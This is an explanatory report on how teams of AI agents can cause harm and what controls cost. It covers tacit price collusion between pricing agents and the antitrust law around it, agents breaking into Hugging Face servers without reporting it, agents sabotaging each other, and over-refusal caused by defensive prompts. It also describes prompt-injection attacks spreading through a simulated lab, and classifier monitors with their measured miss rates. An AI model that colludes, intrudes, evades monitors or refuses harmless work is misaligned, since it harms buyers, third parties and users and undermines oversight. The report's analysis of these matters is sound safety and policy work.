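Keppo's two patient agents kept prices high only by watching each other's prices, which probably broke neither Section 1 nor Article 101. A customer who sued would need further evidence of an agreement. Notes like those of some of Lee's Gemini agents, which mentioned a stable cooperative equilibrium, would not be enough, because the rivals never saw them and a private plan to avoid a price war is not an agreement.

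US regulators have one tool that doesn't depend on an agreement between companies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition". The commission tried to use it against petrol-additive makers that had separately adopted practices making prices easier to match, but an appeals court rejected this in 1984 because the commission had shown neither collusion nor oppressive conduct.

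When rivals buy their agents from the same vendor, each has a contract with the vendor, but customers who sue usually have to show that the rivals also had an understanding with each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred such an understanding among eight film distributors from letters a cinema operator had sent them. Each letter named all eight, so every distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal.

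The EU court reached a similar result in *Eturas* (2016). Travel agencies had been sent a message through an online booking system saying that their discounts would be capped at 3%. Agencies that knew of the message and didn't distance themselves from it could be presumed to have joined in the collusion. By analogy, a charger shop would be taking a risk if it kept using its vendor's agents after the vendor announced that they would stop undercutting each other.

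Without such a message, sharing a vendor may be lawful. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court dismissed claims against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The customers who sued did not argue that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that it dealt with the agreement requirement by alleging that landlords had agreed to share private data through RealPage and to use software that they knew would align their rents. Both claims rest largely on contracts between RealPage and its customers, which are much easier to prove than tacit coordination between programs.

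The department also alleged that the software contained "guardrails", rules that overrode its normal recommendations in ways that tended to raise rents, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. The alleged conduct therefore went well beyond programs reacting to each other.

The department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, with these main terms:

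| Software function | Limit |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Uses only public data and the owner's own private data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training a model | Uses private data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Distinguishing locations | Current models can't go below state level, and future models trained on private data can't go below national level |
| Accepting recommendations automatically | Each landlord sets its own conditions |
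| Limiting changes in rent | The limits are the same for increases and cuts, and each landlord chooses them |

The last term matters because uneven limits alone can raise rents. If software allowed increases of 5% but cuts of only 2%, rents would rise faster in good months than they would fall in bad ones. RealPage must also accept an outside monitor for three years, which the department can extend by 18 months.

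A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continues, according to WSOC-TV. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that case (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Because these cases settled, neither led to a trial verdict on when shared pricing software amounts to an agreement.

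Critics of the federal settlement object that it does not restrict the use of public data. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing", one argued in Common Dreams. The pricing experiments support part of this criticism. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices fell when one agent lost access to its rival's past prices. They take this as support for the department's theory, but any shopper could have seen those prices, and the settlement leaves public asking rents available to every landlord's software.

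A later settlement goes further in some ways. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers, bars it from using outside software trained on other owners' private data, however old. It also bars built-in price floors and any express or tacit agreement with another landlord to use a particular product. The stricter training rule has a large exception, though, because Willow Bridge may still use software that meets the looser RealPage terms.

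The Willow Bridge terms apply to any software that generates or recommends rents, except general-purpose spreadsheets. They would seem to cover a language-model agent that sets rents. If Willow Bridge uses software from any vendor other than RealPage, it must obtain the vendor's certification that the product complies. The developer of a general-purpose model might struggle to certify this if it can't trace everything in its training data.

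### California and New York

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm". Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that this means an algorithm that has at least two users and relies on competitors' data. Sellers may not use one as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and nobody may coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. Lawmakers dropped an earlier proposal to ban the use of competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

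Two charger shops that used the same vendor's agent to track rivals' prices would probably meet the definition. They would break the law only if they had also conspired or if someone had coerced them. AB 325 therefore leaves tacit collusion lawful, but it makes lawsuits easier to start. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. Customers still have to prove the conspiracy later, but if their case survives this first stage, they may get access to the sellers' records, including their agents' prompts and logs.

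A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal penalty for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). If enforcers caught one violation in twenty, a $1 million penalty would by itself deter only violations that gain a company less than $50,000. Customers can also sue for damages, which would raise the total amount paid by a seller that overcharges many people.

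New York has gone further by redefining what counts as an agreement, though only for home rentals. The New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025) contains the text of the law. It applies to software that does all of the following:

1. It collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separately owned landlords.
2. It analyses this information by computer, which includes training an algorithm on it.
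3. It recommends rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

Under the law, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly uses such recommendations to set rents has made an unlawful agreement, even without speaking to another landlord. Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to covering agents that never communicate.

It is unclear whether New York's law covers an agent that reads rivals' public listings. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) advises landlords that software using only their own data is generally safe and that software pooling several landlords' data is risky. The agent falls between these cases. The statute doesn't exempt public data, but a landlord could argue that copying a price from a website isn't collecting it "from" the owner.

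RealPage challenged New York's rent software law on free-speech grounds. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes the company's product as advice and the law as a ban on giving or receiving it. A federal judge granted the injunction, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win on its free-speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The order blocks only part of the law. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that New York has asked the judge to reconsider and that RealPage opposes the request.

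An agent that sets rents itself isn't advising anybody, so its owner would have a weaker free speech claim than a company that sells recommendations. But the New York law covers only software that recommends, so a landlord whose agent sets rents without consulting anyone could argue that the law doesn't apply.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company can't avoid responsibility by saying that an algorithm set the price, because the algorithm is treated as being under its control, much like an employee. The Commission can also fine companies for negligent as well as intentional breaches. A company that gave its agent an open, unmonitored chat channel to rivals could therefore be fined in the EU even if it didn't want a cartel. These rules determine who is responsible for a breach, but they don't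 make it a breach to match rivals' prices without communicating.

UK law has a similar prohibition, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied it to pricing software in 2016. Two companies selling posters on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing programs to carry out the agreement. The case was legally simple because people had made the agreement. In a 2021 review of algorithms, the CMA discussed programs that learn to collude without any agreement, but was unsure how likely this was in real markets.

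The CMA's power to investigate markets is better suited to tacit collusion. If the CMA finds that some feature of a market harms competition, it can order changes even if nobody has broken the law. It could, for example, limit how often sellers' agents change prices. But it would first have to show that the agents were causing the harm, which can take 18 months or more, and it can't fine sellers for what they charged in the meantime.

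Germany gave its competition authority a comparable power in 2023. The European Commission considered one for the whole EU in 2020 but dropped the idea. The Commission can investigate an entire sector, but has to bring a separate case under the ordinary rules to impose a remedy.

### Proposals for closing the gap

One proposal is to audit prices directly, for instance with Hartline's test of whether a seller keeps passing up profitable price cuts. A regulator could run the test without first finding an agreement between sellers, but a seller's failing it wouldn't prove that there was one. Unless lawmakers make failing the test an offence, regulators could use it only to decide which sellers to investigate.

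An offence based on the audit would again be open to Turner's objection, since it would punish a seller for responding sensibly to its rivals. The objection is weaker for software, because a regulator can order an owner to change specific instructions or data rather than tell a manager to stop thinking about competitors.

Bichler and colleagues conclude from their experiments that auditors would also have to examine more than the model and its prompt. They avoid calling the high prices "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law. This distinction is useful because an auditor can measure a price well above the competitive level without deciding whether anyone colluded.

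Limits on pooled data, such as those in the RealPage settlement, are easier to enforce, but they disadvantage small owners with few records of their own. The settlement therefore lets RealPage use another owner's data for a property with less than two years of history, if the property's owner has no comparable data and the other owner's data comes from a different metropolitan area. Extending the limits to public prices would do more to reduce tacit collusion, but buyers need to see those prices.

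Regulators can challenge a merger without proving that the firms agreed to collude. US law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the 2023 federal merger guidelines list pricing algorithms among the tools that can make rivals' behaviour easier to observe. Keppo and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also ask whether a merger would give pricing agents the same objectives, such as the same discount rate. In their experiment, two patient sellers charged more than a patient seller paired with an impatient one.

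This proposal would not cover rivals that end up with the same pricing agent by choosing the same vendor rather than by merging. The evidence that mixing agents lowers prices is also too inconsistent to justify blocking a merger on its own. And after the review, a new owner could change an agent's objective with one line of text.

The most demanding idea is certification, which would require an agent to pass tests before making market decisions. It would catch problems before they harmed buyers. But an agent's behaviour depends on its rivals, so the tester has to choose which rivals to include. Ten models can form 715 different four-seller markets. If each model could have any of five prompts, there would be about 293,000. A tester could cover only a small sample, and a later update to one model could make the results out of date.

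Certification would also favour large vendors that can afford the tests. A lighter version would certify a few facts that a vendor can document, as the Willow Bridge settlement does with the data behind a pricing tool. But these facts are weak evidence of how the tool will price against others. A reasonable compromise might be to require full tests only in markets with few sellers, and to repeat them after major updates.

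### What AI rules cover

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to particular uses of AI or to the developers of powerful models. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not ordinary retail pricing. Few of the Act's duties would therefore apply to the charger shops' agents, however high their prices.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act doesn't mention collusion between AI systems, but its accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should consider, along with conflict and failure to coordinate. EU rules therefore address interacting agents, but through a voluntary code that treats these tendencies as properties of one developer's model. The rules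 don't make anyone responsible for testing a market where several companies' agents interact.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI was testing, so the exemption might have covered them. This gap is significant because companies run some of their largest groups of agents at this stage.

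The commitments that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 are voluntary. According to a Reuters report from December, the steps with deadlines are internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls. None of these steps specifically addresses how a company's agents behave in groups, though an auditor could ask about it, and all of them concern what happens inside one company.

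### Liability when nobody gave the order

An AI agent can't own money or go to prison, so liability has to fall on the people and companies behind it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information that its chatbot had given a passenger, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

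A claim over something like the Hugging Face attack would depend largely on whether the company could have foreseen it. The main US computer crime law applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. A civil negligence claim wouldn't require that intent, but would depend on whether the company took reasonable care. Staff had seen the message board two weeks earlier, which would make it harder for the company to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

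The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects without requiring claimants to prove carelessness. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A shopper who paid too much for a charger couldn't claim, and neither could a company whose servers an agent had broken into. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

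Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents cause harm together. Suppose a shop buys its support and marketing agents from different vendors, and the two agents together leak its customer records. Each vendor can blame the other, or blame the shop for connecting the agents. The shop is the easiest to hold responsible because it chose what each agent could read and send, but it may know the least about how either agent works.

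Liability for high prices depends on whether there was an agreement. US antitrust law makes each member of a conspiracy liable for three times the total overcharge, with no right to recover a share from the others. If the agents of three charger shops overcharged buyers by a total of $1 million and a court found an agreement, the buyers could collect $3 million from any one of the shops. If the agents had reached the same prices by watching each other's listings, the buyers would probably get nothing.

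## What the controls cost in efficiency and autonomy

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but the company still has to decide how much prevention is worthwhile. Controls require spending on software and staff, and they can also reduce agents' efficiency and autonomy.

Suppose a charger shop's agents need approval for every refund, email and price change. The shop has to pay for the computing used by the checks and wait for the answers. If warnings make the agents so suspicious that they ignore reasonable requests from each other, they cooperate less. If the shop takes away their memory or internet access, some jobs become slower or impossible. The agents and the shop's owner also lose discretion, since neither can act on a good idea that the rules forbid.

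When a control breaks up collusion, buyers keep money that the seller would have taken as profit. The seller may also count this as a cost, but it isn't a cost to society as a whole.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks and 2% of them cause $300 of damage each, for a total of $6,000. Reviewing every task at $2 each would cost $2,000. If the reviews prevented 80% of the damage, they would save $4,800, leaving the company $2,800 better off.

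Adding a second, identical review costs another $2,000, but only $1,200 of damage is left to prevent. If the second review stops 80% of that, it saves $960 and the company loses $1,040 on it. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it saves nothing and the company loses the full $2,000.

In general, a check is worth its cost per task, *c*, if

*c* < *hDe*

where *h* is the share of tasks that still cause harm, *D* is the damage from each and *e* is the share of the harm that the check prevents. With no review in place, the limit is 0.02 × $300 × 0.8, or $4.80. With one review in place, *h* is only 0.4% and the limit falls to 96 cents. A second review at $2 would therefore pay only if each harmful task did more than $625 of damage, or if the company could aim it well. If a tenth of the tasks accounted for all the remaining harm, reviewing only those would cost $200 and save $960.

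False alarms add to the cost. If the original review also blocks 5% of the 980 harmless tasks, and each block wastes $20 of work, the company loses another $980 and its net gain falls to $1,820.

### Computing and delay

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this trade-off for its coding tool, Claude Code. The tool used to ask users to approve most commands. In its newer "auto mode", a separate model called a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a quick filter first gives a one-word answer, and the classifier reasons at length only about actions the filter flags. The table shows the error rates:

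| | Harmless actions blocked | Risky, unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

In a job with 500 harmless actions, the filter alone would block about 43, and the full system about two. The extra reasoning makes long jobs practical, but it also lets more risky actions through. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 real cases.

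Anthropic also saves computing by letting agents read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check, since users can reverse the edits later. Teams of agents need extra checks, though. To a subagent, an instruction from its manager agent looks like a request from the user, so the classifier checks the task when the manager assigns it. It checks again when the subagent reports back, in case something the subagent read caused it to misbehave.

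Isolation takes more effort to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. A failure of isolation can be more disruptive than this upkeep. For example, after an agent got online in September, OpenAI lost 11 days of training on its most capable models.

### Defences that make agents less cooperative

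In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs. Once the agents had started work, an attacker sent one of them a message designed to make the group cause an explosion. Agents that believed the message often passed it on in their own words.

The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One was a written instruction to beware of suspicious messages. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of having safely refused a different malicious request. Each also had an active version, in which the agent warned its colleagues as well. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they carried out. The averages across models were:

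| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction, active | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Vaccine, active | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented some explosions but made agents refuse far more harmless requests. With the active instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions, but it accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. GPT-3.5 became less helpful with the instructions and also had more explosions. On average, the vaccines didn't make agents refuse more harmless requests, perhaps because an example shows an agent what an attack looks like, while a general warning makes anything unusual seem suspect. But the vaccines didn't work for every model. GPT-4o mini had an explosion in half of its runs with the passive vaccine, the same as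 with no defence.

The tests used old models and simple attacks in one imaginary laboratory. They also used agents' acceptance of odd requests as a stand-in for how well the agents work together. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest measuring what the whole team achieves. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) applies the term "multi-agent security tax" to coordination controls and monitoring in general, and lists avoiding the tax in large systems as an open problem.

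Two experiments by Anthropic show why simply making agents more suspicious is a poor remedy. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, so scepticism helped. In the other, four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent, so the group needed to trust a lone dissenter. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent given all the facts nearly always did. Mythos 5 scored about 85% in both experiments, which suggests that better judgement can help agents both discount false reports and listen to a lone dissenter, while a general increase in suspicion can't do both.

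A team's structure can also make it safer without making it worse at its job. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) varied agents' roles, memory and lines of communication. Attacks succeeded up to 3.8 times as often in some designs as in others that did no better on legitimate tasks. But no design was safest in every setting. The researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, reports that the safest communication layout in one setting was the riskiest in another, and that security was not consistently related to performance. A company may therefore find a safer design that performs just as well, but it has to pay for the testing to find it.

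### What agents lose when they work apart

Preventing agents from communicating would make it harder for them to plan an attack together, but it could also make them less useful. A comparison by Anthropic gives some idea of how much. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, using a shared forum and reviewing each other's findings. It compared them with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

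The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), or 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or 3.2 per million, so the group looks three times as efficient.

Much of that advantage came from where the agents looked. The independent agents had to stay in each project's core code, while about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. The group found roughly 133 flaws in the core code, or 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The group also had more freedom to choose its targets, so the experiment can't show how much the forum itself helped. Letting independent agents search anywhere would separate the two effects.

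The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a company that banned communication between agents would miss many flaws that a group would find, though relying only on a group would also miss some. Anthropic reports that agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and it expects such groups to be the more effective method in future.

Separating agents hurts their performance more when they depend on each other. In Paliskara's experiment with a shared computing budget, groups did far worse when their agents couldn't message each other. Some agents keep apart without being told to. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game together, those running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by staying out of each other's files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted, so agents can sometimes avoid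 conflict without giving up joint work.

Restricting memory has a similar drawback. Luo and colleagues object that it takes away what makes agents useful for long projects. If an agent's memory of last week is erased to stop it colluding, it also loses what it learned from fixing a bug that week. Their own method left agents' memory intact and task success unchanged, but it requires retraining the model, which customers of a commercial model often can't do. A long memory can also be a disadvantage, since models in some repeated games cooperate less when they can see more of the past.

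Developers could also stop training models to work with subagents, since OpenAI suspects this training taught its agents to look for collaborators. But OpenAI trains them this way so that they can split up a job and finish it faster, and it doesn't report how much speed it would lose by stopping. Anderson expects developers to do more of this training as they give agents larger tasks, so stopping would probably slow agents down more in the future.

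Training agents to be less persistent would have the same problem. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex tasks, and points out that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut. Penalizing every unexpected method would therefore discourage useful ones too.

### Approval fatigue

An agent's autonomy is the range of actions it may take without approval. Making the agent ask before it acts limits that autonomy, but people who answer such requests all day stop reading them.

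Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Some rejections will be about quality rather than safety, but users evidently read the plans.

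To test users' attention directly, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

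The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Having both check every command, like the second review in the earlier example, would therefore have raised the total only from 937 to 943, and would have required all those interruptions.

Testers working on a practice project have less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

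Another test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found the classifier much less reliable. Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling a job. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). Some of the risky actions may never have reached the classifier, because it doesn't check edits inside a project.

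The two results are compatible. The testers' commands were obviously dangerous, whereas in the ambiguous jobs it was hard to tell what the user had authorised. Anthropic's engineers found the same weakness in most of the misses they examined, where the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. They advise against replacing careful human review with auto mode where a mistake could do serious damage.

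Users also turn off controls that interrupt them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other three quarters, manual approval stops about 10% overall. Auto mode takes some of this choice away from users. It ignores their broadest standing permissions, and it is designed never to approve sending secrets outside. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

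### When an agent should stop and ask

Suppose a question takes $2 of the user's time and a wrong guess would cost $300. If the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 2/300, or about 0.7%. If the user catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the agent should ask only when that chance is above 4.9%. An agent that asks about everything makes its questions less valuable, because the user checks each one less carefully. It would do better to save questions for decisions that are uncertain and hard to reverse, and to combine small questions into a plan that the user will read.

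Some instructions have unstated limits, such as size, price and delivery time in Anthropic's example, "buy me new shoes". An agent can often infer these limits, but it can't infer which of two people has the final say when their instructions conflict.

The agents that fought over one codebase had this problem. When some of them settled the fight by tournament, the losers gave up what their users had asked for. That was better for everyone than further sabotage, and no outcome could have satisfied all three users. But the fastest program might have been a bad choice for a user who needed the backend in Go, perhaps because nobody on the team knew Rust. The agents could have stopped fighting without choosing a winner, and many did leave the choice to a human. Waiting would have done little harm, since the old Python version presumably still worked.

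### Discretion or deference

The argument for giving agents wide discretion is that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and a person approving the fiftieth request of the day may add little. An agent's own judgement can also prevent harm when the controls around it have failed. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that worked out that another agent was probably uploading malicious data to Hugging Face. It called this "malicious" and declined to take part, whereas an agent trained simply to go along with others would have joined in.

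The case for deference is that agents' judgement is unreliable in ways that are hard to predict, and copies of one model tend to misjudge the same things. Suppose 100 employees each have an independent 1% chance of making a bad decision. On average one of them will, and the other 99 can help correct it. One hundred identical agents in the same situation may make the same number of bad decisions on average, but if their errors coincide completely, all 100 go wrong together 1% of the time. The Hugging Face attack also counts against relying on agents' conscience, since hundreds of them joined in and none is known to have told a human.

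Many of the agents in that attack deferred to each other, but agents trained to resist their peers may also resist correction by people. According to work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that Anderson cites, a group can resist correction even when each agent in it accepts correction. Making every agent obedient to its own user is therefore not enough to keep the group under control.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate an agent's discretion to stop from its discretion to act. An agent that wrongly refuses a task usually wastes some of its user's time, whereas one that wrongly breaks into a server may harm people who never agreed to the risk. This favours letting agents refuse, pause and report freely, but requiring an authorised person's approval before they affect anyone else's systems. But if agents turned down nearly half of all harmless requests, as they did under one of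 Peigné's instructions, users would soon look for a less cautious model.

### Cheap controls and harm to outsiders

Several controls appear to impose little burden for what they prevent. Peigné's active vaccine needs only a short addition to an agent's memory. OpenAI already had the production prompt and software that sharply reduced attacks on infrastructure in its experiments. It left them out of the July test because they could have hidden some of its models' ability. OpenAI doesn't report how the prompt and software affect performance on legitimate work, so their full burden is unknown.

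A company may skip even a cheap control if others get most of the benefit. In the 1,000-task example, if $250 of each $300 in damage falls on outsiders, the company loses only $1,000 without a review. Reviewing every task at $2 each would save the company $800 but cost it $2,000, leaving it $1,200 worse off, even though the company and outsiders together would save $2,800 after paying for the review. The company would have to bear at least $125 of the damage from each harmful task for the review to be worth buying.

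The burden of the Hugging Face attack was split in much this way. OpenAI reports that the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products, while Hugging Face had to deal with intruders on its production servers. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an open-source maintainer had to fend off pressure from people an agent had invented. Neither Hugging Face nor the maintainer had any say in how carefully the tests were run.

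Compensation or fines can make the company pay for the harm, but only if victims discover it and can trace it. Buyers who each overpay a few cents because of colluding agents may never notice or find out why. Rules that require a control in advance avoid this problem, although they can impose the same paperwork on a two-person vendor as on a large one. The developer can also pay for the control. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the classifier's computing in August 2026, which removed one reason for them to turn it off.
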